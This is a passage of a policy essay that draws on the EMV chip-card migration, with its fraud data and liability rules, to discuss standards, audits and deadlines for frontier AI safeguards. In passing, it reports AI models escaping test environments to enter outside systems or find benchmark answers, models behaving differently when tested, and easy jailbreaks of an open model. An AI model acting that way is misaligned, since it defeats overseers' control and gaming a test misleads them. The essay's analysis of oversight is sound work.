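| 2008 | 0.049% | €649 million | 56% |
| 2009 | 0.050% | €684 million | 57% |
| 2010 | 0.040% | €648 million | 61% |
| 2011 | 0.036% | €655 million | 78% |
| 2012 | 0.038% | €794 million | 81% |
| 2016 | 0.041% | €1,320 million | 83% |

Losses to counterfeit cards were €344 million in 2010, 11 percent less than in 2007. In its announcement of the report, the ECB (2012) named better security in cards and payment equipment, above all the chip, as the main reason for lower fraud at terminals and cash machines. Two trends support this explanation. Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose by 16 percent over the same three years, so the fall in counterfeiting was not part of a general decline in card crime. Counterfeiters also moved to older equipment, shifting between 2007 and 2009 from cash machines to shop terminals, which were about two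 years behind in the upgrade. In 2010, as terminals caught up, counterfeit fraud in shops fell and some of it moved back to cash machines. The 2010 data also included more card schemes than the 2007 data, so the true fall in counterfeiting was probably larger than 11 percent.

The share of counterfeit fraud that took place outside SEPA rose from 51 percent in 2007 to 61 percent in 2010 and 78 percent in 2011. The ECB described this as a partial shift of the problem to countries where chips were not yet common. But between 2007 and 2011 the share rose mostly because counterfeit fraud fell inside SEPA, and little of that fraud seems to have reappeared elsewhere as counterfeiting. Total counterfeit fraud was 34 percent lower in 2011 than in 2007. Together with the percentages in the table, this implies that counterfeit fraud inside SEPA fell from roughly €190 million in 2007 to €135 million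 in 2010 and €55 million in 2011. Outside SEPA it was about €200 million in each of those years, although it was higher in 2008 and 2009.

Losses to counterfeit cards inside SEPA fell most steeply after the deadline, dropping by more than half in 2011, while joint readiness rose only from 73 to 83 percent. The last part of an upgrade may do more good than its size suggests, because it removes many of the remaining places where a copied stripe works. One year's figures can't establish this, and banks were also improving their fraud detection.

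Card-not-present fraud, by contrast, rose from €571 million in 2007 to €648 million in 2010, and its share of all card fraud rose from 48 to 52 percent. The chip could not prevent this kind of fraud. Some of the increase probably came from thieves moving online, where they could use details copied from a card's stripe. But people were also buying far more online. The ECB estimated from partial data that card-not-present payments grew by 15 to 20 percent a year between 2008 and 2012, compared with 4 percent for all card payments. Card-not-present fraud grew by only 13 percent in the three years to 2010, so the average online purchase may have become safer.

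Britain offers the clearest evidence that chips did not simply push fraud into card-not-present purchases. All its cards had chips, yet its card-not-present fraud fell by a third in the years after 2007. The UK Cards Association credited 3-D Secure, which asks buyers for extra proof of identity at checkout, and software that screens orders for signs of fraud. Such measures spread more slowly elsewhere. By 2016, card-not-present fraud across Europe had reached €1.32 billion, or 73 percent of all card fraud. Total card fraud that year was 0.041 percent of card spending, almost exactly the same share as in 2010.

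## Choosing the standard that AI developers would adopt

The ECB could report that 81 percent of cards had a chip at the end of 2010 because a written standard, EMV, defined what counted as a chip card. AI developers have no equivalent. Their most prominent joint commitment, the White House Accord, lets each company decide what its safeguards must achieve. The other candidates in late 2026 contain some requirements that an auditor could check and many that call for judgement.

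### What made EMV usable

The EMV standard was written before anyone set a deadline for adopting it. Its creators published the first specifications in the 1990s and version 4.0 in December 2000, seventeen months before the banks' White Paper. When the banks made their promise, they could look up what a compliant card or terminal had to do.

Laboratories could test each type of device separately. They checked that a terminal's contacts and signals worked with any EMV chip, and then that its software followed the payment steps in the specification. If one terminal passed, the approval covered every terminal of the same model, so a shop only had to buy an approved one.

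EMVCo accredited independent laboratories to test devices, reviewed their results and issued time-limited approvals, so banks did not have to rely on manufacturers' own claims. This system was better at showing that devices worked together than at showing that they resisted attack. In October 2010, two months before the deadline, the ECB was still waiting for the industry to propose a permanent structure for certifying the security of cards and terminals.

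### A card could comply and still be easy to counterfeit

EMV let issuers choose among methods for proving that a card was genuine, and the cheapest, static data authentication, was weak. The weakness mattered when a terminal approved a payment offline, without contacting the issuer. The terminal could not then check the chip's one-time code, because that requires the issuer's copy of the secret key. Instead, it read a digital signature that the issuer had computed from the card's data when making the card. Anyone can check such a signature with a public key, but only the issuer can create one.

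The signature was the same at every payment, so a thief could copy it, like the code on a magnetic stripe. A counterfeiter could load the copied data and signature onto a blank chip programmed to accept any PIN. The terminal would find a valid signature, receive confirmation of the PIN and approve the payment. These counterfeits became known as "yes cards". The issuer would notice the false one-time code, but for an offline payment it saw the code only after the thief had left the shop.

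A stronger method, dynamic data authentication, gives each chip its own private key. The chip uses this key to sign a new number from the terminal each time, so a thief can't reuse old signatures. These chips cost more, and British banks at first chose chips with static authentication. Both kinds complied with EMV, so a deadline for EMV cards gave issuers no reason to pay for the better one.

The approval tests had a similar gap. Bond and colleagues, who found the cash machines with predictable numbers, pointed out that a machine only had to produce different numbers in four consecutive payments to pass. A machine that counted upwards would have met that requirement. A test of AI safeguards could have the same flaw, since a filter might block every question on a published list of dangerous ones but let the same questions through in another language.

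### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of the six companies signed the Accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the "super intelligence" in the Accord's title is the administration's term for AI in general. The text is one page long, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it "deliberately light-touch". It contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

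| Layer | What the company must do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
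| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices as models become more capable, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text. They accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. The Accord has no technical threshold, such as a capability level at which a company must add a particular safeguard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that it also sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. The December dates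 are voluntary too.

For the last three layers, it is already easy to check whether a company has formed a team, hired an auditor and appointed a committee. But a company could do all of this without improving any safeguards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires one on 31 December has met its commitment whatever the auditor later finds.

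The first layer covers the safeguards themselves and is much harder to test. It requires "robust" controls but doesn't define the word. The external auditor then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter designed to stop half of all attempts at misuse would pass if it stopped half. The shoe shop's old terminal would also have passed, because it read magnetic stripes correctly.

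The requirement that models do not hack other systems is more concrete, because a break-in would be clear evidence of failure. A year without a known break-in would be weaker evidence that a company's models met the requirement, since the company may have missed one.

The minimum internal standards due in January could supply what the first layer lacks. But the White House calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), which suggests that each company will write its own. Six companies could then meet the same deadline with six different standards, some perhaps no stricter than current practice. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form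 or had previously promised them.

The Accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. EMVCo dealt with the same problem by accrediting the laboratories.

The promise of regular meetings may be the most useful part of the Accord for developing a common standard. EMV also came from rivals who wrote a specification together. But the companies have not said which body would maintain the standard, how they would settle disagreements or when a first version is due. On the day of the signing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that "how we address those risks is still under discussion".

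### Security levels for model weights

The most developed candidate covers the theft of model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level has recommended measures, such as keeping the weights on a few closely guarded machines.

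An auditor could pass or fail many of these measures. Suppose a model file is 2 terabytes and the standard caps the data leaving its servers at 50 gigabytes a day. Copying the file out would take 40 days. The auditor could place a dummy file of the same size on the servers, try to send it out, and see whether the cap holds and how soon an alarm goes off. The auditor could also check how many people can read the weights without a second person's approval.

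The level as a whole is harder to certify, because the certifier has to predict whether a developer could probably stop a criminal group. Skilled testers can try to break in, but a fair test of level 5 would need testers as good as a major intelligence service. RAND's researchers did not think a developer could reach that level without government help.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular capabilities, and the SL5 Task Force has been working on detailed requirements for level 5. The task force's work is closer to what made EMV usable, because a developer can't implement a security level until someone has specified the equipment and procedures it requires.

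### The EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. The code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers misuse, loss of control and theft.

A draft of the chapter set RAND's level 3 as the minimum for security. Under the final text, each developer must instead state which attackers it is guarding against, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. That is looser, but the chapter also lists specific measures, including a register of every device that stores the weights, which an auditor could compare with the devices. The deadlines for reporting accidents are equally clear. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity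 breach, such as the theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office.

The central decision, whether a model is safe enough, is harder to audit because each developer defines its own levels of risk, explains why they are appropriate and decides whether its model stays within them. An auditor could fail a developer that defined no levels or skipped the evaluations. But two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

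### Developers' own frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties safeguards to capabilities. For example, if tests indicate that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger protection before releasing it. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and had the safeguards in place by the release.

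The threshold may not have been in the right place. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI companies by contract, explains that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. The three companies also use different categories, so a model that triggers extra protection at one might not at another.

A company can also rewrite its own framework, whereas a bank could not have changed the definition of an EMV card in the month its cards were due. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its third level of protection, it narrowed the level's definition to exclude protection against insiders with extensive access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since stopping such insiders is very demanding.

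The ECB objected more generally to such self-set standards in 2010, when banks were choosing their own security measures. It argued that a bank's tolerance for risk may differ from society's, so decisions that suit each bank can leave the whole system with too little security. The argument seems stronger for AI, because a bank paid for much of the fraud on its own cards, whereas most of the harm from an engineered virus would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

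These frameworks would still be useful in drafting a shared standard because they contain tests and safeguards that companies have already tried. The companies could begin by comparing the frameworks' thresholds and agreeing on one set.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it. The day before the Accord was signed, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. A standard that applied only at release would not cover a model while it was used only inside the company. It might also give a company a reason to hold a model back, since the company could keep using it for research without complying. Chip cards didn't have this problem, because a card that a bank never issued could do no harm.

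An unreleased model can do harm if thieves steal its weights or if it reaches outside systems from the developer's own computers. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

Existing rules handle this unevenly. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order Trump signed in June 2026 to create a voluntary review of certain models before release. The preamble of the EU's AI Act exempts a model used purely for a company's internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It isn't obvious whether a secret model used to develop the next public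 one would be exempt. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The White House Accord covers "training and deployment", which is broader than release, but doesn't specify whether deployment includes use by a company's own staff.

A better rule would probably start each safeguard when the danger it addresses begins. Developers would protect the weights during training, as soon as they were worth stealing. Monitoring would start when the model could first run commands, even if only for employees. A misuse filter could wait until people outside the company had access, unless the company also wanted to guard against misuse by its own staff. The auditor would need a list of unreleased models, which companies have strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

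### A fixed specification or a moving one

Companies could write down exactly what each safeguard must do, as EMV did for cards, or promise to follow the best current practice. A fixed specification is easier to check but goes out of date. EMV's static data authentication took years to become a serious problem, but an AI filter that stops every known attack in January may fail against a new one in March. According to *Who Can Say No?*, existing ways of supervising dangerous technologies were developed for slower ones and never had to handle a system that can "read the check and plan around it". A payment terminal works the same way in a laboratory as in a shop, but an AI model might behave differently in testing than in use.

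A duty to follow best practice avoids going out of date but is hard to audit. In 2010, the ECB called on the market to adopt "state-of-the-art" authentication for online payments by the end of 2012. A bank or shop could argue that almost any reasonable method qualified. EU law later required at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An auditor can check that, but the rule took effect only in September 2019, almost seven years after the ECB's date. The EU's AI code is also hard to audit where it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations.

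Numbered editions would be a reasonable compromise. Each would contain exact requirements and a date, and the companies would replace it on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year. EMV worked roughly like this. EMVCo revised the specifications and its approvals expired, and the card schemes later required European issuers to use dynamic authentication in new cards. AI would need much shorter intervals and an emergency procedure for serious weaknesses discovered between editions.

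An edition could also fix the method and the pass mark but keep the test questions secret. The auditors could write new ones for each test, so a developer could not pass by preparing for the old ones. If auditors made 300 independent attempts to get instructions for a dangerous virus past a filter and none succeeded, they could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind was below about 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at a 1 percent success rate, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a skilled attacker would learn from the failures. The companies would have to decide how low the rate should be, and whether to cut off users who keep trying.

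Protecting model weights and monitoring AI agents look like the best subjects for the standard's first edition, because auditors can test both with dummy files and planted commands. Filters would need an agreed pass mark, and deciding whether a new model is safe to release would still rest largely on judgement. But developers have reason to protect their weights whatever their rivals do, so weight protection may be the safeguard that least needs a common deadline, even if it is the easiest to standardise.

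## Deciding who must take part and by what date

After agreeing on a standard for AI safeguards, developers would still have to decide when it takes effect and whom it covers. The banks set a deadline of the end of 2010 for every general-purpose card in SEPA. AI developers probably can't do the same, because AI models change far more in five years than payment cards do, and some of the most capable models come from companies that an agreement among the main American developers wouldn't cover.

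### What a fixed date does

A fixed date lets people who have never met prepare for the same change. A bank that knew in 2006 that its stripe-only cards had to be replaced by the end of 2010 could spread the cost over several budgets and issue chip cards as the old ones expired. Terminal makers could build up stock for the rush of orders they expected before the deadline. The shoe shop could plan to buy a chip terminal when its old one wore out, as long as that happened before the deadline.

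Suppose frontier developers agreed to limit how much data can leave their model servers, starting on 1 July 2027. Each security team could request the money in its next budget. Network equipment suppliers would know that several customers wanted the same thing by then, and auditors could train staff to test the limits. Each developer would also know that its rivals were due to bear the same cost from the same day.

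All this depends on people believing the date. The banks' date for the new credit transfers did little, because hardly anyone expected the old formats to stop working then. A date that everyone believes can also cause a shortage of specialists, since everyone needs the same few at once. The companies in the White House Accord all have to hire an external auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026, so auditors and evaluators will probably be in high demand that December.

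### One date, staged dates or a trigger

A single date for everyone is the easiest to explain and to check, and no developer has to go first. But the date has to suit the slowest developer. If one needs eighteen months to rebuild its data centres and the others need four months, either the others wait or the slow one breaks its promise.

Staged dates ease this problem. Under the SEPA Cards Framework, compliant cards were to be available from January 2008 and to be the only cards in circulation after 2010. The card schemes introduced their liability shift country by country. AI developers could set different dates for different functions. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights mostly involves changes to software and procedure, so it could take effect within weeks. New hardware to limit outgoing data could come later.

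The deadline could also be later for smaller companies. That would help them with costs, but the danger of a model depends on what it can do, not on the size of the company that trained it. A user refused by five large companies could turn to a smaller one until its deadline arrived.

A capability trigger makes a safeguard due when a model can do a specified thing, rather than on a set date. OpenAI has such a trigger for hacking, which it calls the "Critical" threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While its Astra model was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the model reaching this threshold and had stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls.

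With a trigger, nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive or, if progress stalls, pay for protection against abilities that no model has. But a developer can't confirm that a model has reached the trigger until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to order equipment. A company can also reach the trigger while working on something else. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute thinks hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

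Test results may also be ambiguous, as OpenAI's were. The safer rule is to apply the safeguard unless the developer can show its model is below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could put off the safeguard by testing less.

For a joint upgrade, the most serious drawback of a trigger is that the members no longer share a deadline. The leading developer reaches the threshold first and must add the safeguard while its rivals sell unrestricted models. Those rivals may soon reach the threshold too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same. The members could also agree that once one developer crosses the threshold, all of them have sixty days to put the safeguard on any model close to that level.

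For expensive safeguards, combining a fixed date with a threshold looks better than using either alone. Every member would build and test the stronger protection by the date, then switch it on for any model that reached the threshold. Suppliers and finance departments would have a date to plan around, and the safeguard would slow down staff and customers only when the danger was real. Cheap measures such as two-person approval may as well have just a fixed date.

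### How far ahead the date can be

The banks gave themselves a little over five years from the Framework to the deadline. The chip card changed little in that time, whereas the hacking abilities of AI models changed enormously in eight months of 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, while the next-best model completed only 16 steps on average. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed, although the testers had not planted any way in.

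*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

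The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a threshold based on the small network and set in April would have been little help in distinguishing the best models by December. The same is true of the harder test, which the models passed the first time anyone used it. A capability trigger therefore needs new tests, and test writers have to produce them faster than developers improve their models.

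AISI also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that the length a frontier model could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time had been eight months.

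The difference matters a great deal over the 63 months the banks had. A doubling time of eight months would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 235 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. A doubling time of 4.7 months would take it to more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of work. These figures are not forecasts, since the trend may not last. But anyone setting a deadline five years ahead would know almost nothing about the models it would apply to.

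At the faster rate, the tasks become 2.4 times as long in six months and about six times as long in a year. Anyone writing detailed requirements can probably look only three to twelve months ahead and still have some idea of what the models will be able to do. The Accord's dates, three and four months after the signing, fit this range, but they are for hiring an auditor and forming a committee, which are quick jobs. Special server hardware could take longer than a year to design and install, so developers would have to start on it before they knew which model would need it.

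### Two later deadlines that slipped

Short intervals help only if the dates are kept. On 14 September 2019, the EU began requiring two kinds of proof for online payments, a rule known as strong customer authentication. The rule applied to banks and payment firms, but customers could not comply until online shops changed their checkout pages, and many shops were not ready.

Three months before the date, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the national supervisors, let them give firms extra time. In October 2019 it set the end of that extra time at 31 December 2020. Britain allowed longer, eventually until March 2022. The law had not changed, but the supervisors held off enforcing it against firms that were moving towards compliance. Strict enforcement could have been costly. A consultancy, CMSPI, estimated in 2020 that failed and abandoned purchases might cost merchants outside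 Britain €108 billion in 2021.

The rule was thus delayed by parties it did not directly bind, much like the shops that had to buy chip terminals. AI developers could face the same difficulty when they monitor agents. If a business customer's own staff has to approve risky commands, the customer, not the developer, must decide who will do it and how quickly.

The EU's AI Act shows a different cause of delay. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards on how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to apply most of these rules six months after confirming that the standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI inside products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules would apply twelve months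 after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. An agreement on the high-risk deadlines followed in May 2026, according to PPC Land. The proposal did not change the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers and had applied since August 2025.

The Commission's proposal itself combined a trigger with a date. The law would apply once the standard was ready, or on a final date at the latest, so a late standard could not delay it indefinitely. The banks did not need this arrangement because EMV was finished before they chose 2010. AI developers might need it because they have no finished standard.

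Most of the EU allowed more than fifteen months of extra time for online payments, and the Commission's final date would have delayed the main high-risk rules by sixteen. At AISI's faster rate, models would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing roughly ten-hour ones in that time. The postponed edition of the standard could therefore be out of date before a delay that long ended.

The members of an AI agreement could decide in advance that if one company misses the deadline, it still applies to the others, and the late company can't release its next model until its safeguards are ready. But the late company could still use the model internally, where its weights could be stolen, so this rule would work better for misuse filters than for protecting weights.

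### Developers outside the agreement

European banks could cover almost every card because each issuer belonged to a card scheme. AI has no equivalent scheme, so a company can publish a model without joining anything. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight model comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The strongest American one, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which is not among the six companies in the White House Accord.

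How much an agreement could achieve without these developers depends partly on how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

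The lag in hacking is longer. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in 2025. It warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

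These figures give a rough idea of how long a filter on closed models can keep an ability from people who would misuse it. Suppose that in March a closed model becomes able to break into hardened company networks, and its developer's filter blocks every such request. By September or October, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model that can do the same. Its developer may have trained it to refuse, but nobody can force a user to keep that training or run a filter.

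A head start of half a year can still be useful. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start, which ended about five months later when GLM-5.3 arrived. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

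Developers who don't take part weaken some safeguards more than others. A filter on a closed model loses much of its public benefit once an equally capable open model exists. Protecting the weights keeps its value, because a thief who copied the best closed model would have its capabilities without waiting for open models to catch up. Monitoring also keeps much of its value, because it stops a developer's own agents from doing damage, whatever other companies' agents do.

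The chip-card upgrade didn't cover every country either, and after the chip arrived, counterfeit fraud on European cards became concentrated in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. Card issuers could respond by refusing stripe payments from abroad, but a hospital attacked with an AI model from outside the agreement has no equivalent option.

If an agreement had to wait for every capable developer, one company could block it. The agreement would probably work better if it started with the companies that have the most advanced models, since they create each new danger first, and stayed open to others. Each company could make its promise conditional on a named group of rivals making the same one. Companies would then not have to fear moving alone, though they could still be tempted to break the promise later.

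### An outsider that cut its own model's hacking skills

Moonshot adopted a safeguard without any such agreement. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

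*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking skill, which nobody had set out to teach, grew steadily with further training. Moonshot traced it to security content in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

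| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one before it. Anyone can test the weights, which have been public since 4 November, but checking the effect of the cuts would also require the version without them.

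Still, this kind of safeguard suits open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. A user can delete a filter in minutes but would have to train the model further to restore the missing skills.

Moonshot also said that, as a principle, it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This capability trigger moves with other companies' releases. If the leading closed developers held back a dangerous ability for an extra three months, and Moonshot kept to its principle, its open models would have to wait longer too. An agreement among American companies could therefore slow down a Chinese company that had not signed it.

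Moonshot's restraint is weak evidence of what other companies will do. The company had its own reasons to look careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and its K3 model had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than Moonshot's on the same test, and Z.ai had recently released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were easy to bypass.

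### Smaller developers and the unpublished rules

In the United States, Trump's order of June 2026 uses a capability threshold rather than a fixed date to decide which models need extra attention. Officials set the threshold with classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House postponed signing it after industry objected, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. The final order rules out any compulsory licence.

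A voluntary scheme of this kind may mainly attract the companies that need it least. PPC Land quotes the consultant Craig McDonogh, who expects companies that already test thoroughly to take part and gain the government's endorsement, while those that test less decline and face no consequences. He also expects developers in China to stay out under any circumstances.

On 4 August 2026 the administration presented the detailed framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and they agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a risk to national security, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Smaller and open-source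 developers worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules and that the result would favour closed models.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which could help or hurt their developers. Those developers avoid a delay of up to 30 days before release, which helps a company trying to catch up. But customers may come to prefer models they regard as government-approved, and developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit theirs.

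It is reasonable to keep the exact test questions secret. Developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a published set of hacking tests might help attackers. But the threshold itself should be public, because a company can't budget for a safeguard if it doesn't know what level of ability makes it compulsory. OpenAI publishes the definition of its "Critical" level without publishing every test behind it. For chip cards, banks of any size could read the EMV specifications, and the Framework required card schemes to publish their terms of admission.

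Many small firms would not need their own date because they build on a frontier developer's model. A company that makes a legal assistant this way sends its customers' questions through that developer's filters, much as a savings bank came under the Framework through its card scheme. Small companies that train highly capable models themselves are the difficult cases. The same capability threshold should apply to them as to Google, perhaps with a shared testing service to reduce the cost. Associations represented small banks in the EPC, and similar representation would at least let small AI developers see the rules before they had to follow them.

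## Giving every developer a reason to comply

A developer that has agreed to a standard and a deadline can still gain by missing the deadline. Visa and Mastercard addressed this by charging fraud losses to the party that was late. AI companies have no such rule. Criminals move to the weakest target, which hurt slow banks and shops but may even bring a slow AI developer extra customers.

### Who pays for a counterfeit card

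Suppose a thief copies the stripe of the shoe buyer's card onto a blank one and uses it to buy boots for €200. The shoe buyer complains and gets the money back, so either the issuer or the acquirer bears the loss. Before the liability shift, it was generally the issuer, but since then it has depended on who had upgraded. The table follows the American rules of October 2015, as the U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017) describes them.

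| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for the counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Stripe only | Acquirer or shop |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |

Only the first row differs from the old rule. In a guide for merchants, Visa justifies this change by saying that the issuer has invested in the chip and the merchant has not.

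The rule gives issuers a reason to move first. An issuer that switches to chip cards benefits whether or not shops upgrade their terminals, because a copied card without the chip fails at a chip terminal, and the acquirer pays for the fraud at an old one. An acquirer gains nothing from chip terminals while its shops' customers carry only stripe cards, but each new chip card makes it liable for more of the fraud at its old terminals, so the two sides stop waiting for each other.

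Other rules cover payments that bypass the chip. If a terminal fails to read the chip and uses the stripe instead, the issuer pays, as long as the acquirer marked the payment as a fallback and the issuer approved it. If a cashier types in the card number, the shop pays. American Express, Discover and Mastercard also made the acquirer or shop liable when a thief uses a stolen chip-and-PIN card at a terminal that can't ask for a PIN, but Visa left that loss with the issuer. A scheme can therefore attach a separate cost to each missing safeguard.

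### When upgrading pays for itself

The liability shift doesn't make everyone upgrade at once. An acquirer with 10,000 terminals, for example, might have to pay an extra €60 a year for each chip terminal, or €600,000 in total. If it keeps its old terminals, it pays for €400,000 of fraud a year under the shift, all of which the chip would prevent. Keeping the old terminals therefore saves it €200,000 a year.

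Then the neighbouring acquirers upgrade. Thieves take their copied cards to shops that still accept them, and the slow acquirer's fraud bill rises to €900,000. Upgrading would now save it €300,000 a year. If it had expected its neighbours to convert by a certain date, it could have ordered the terminals before fraud increased.

Shortly before Europe's liability shift of January 2005, Nick Mourant of the supermarket chain Tesco told American Banker that "card fraud always migrates to the weakest link." A spokesperson for British retailers said the banks had used the threat of migrating fraud to press shops to upgrade. The banks also offered to cut card fees by 0.1 percentage points for large retailers that switched. A retailer with annual card sales of €100 million would save €100,000 a year.

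Displaced fraud is a crude incentive. If five such acquirers all upgraded, together they would spend €3 million a year to prevent €2 million of fraud, yet none would want to be the last with old terminals.

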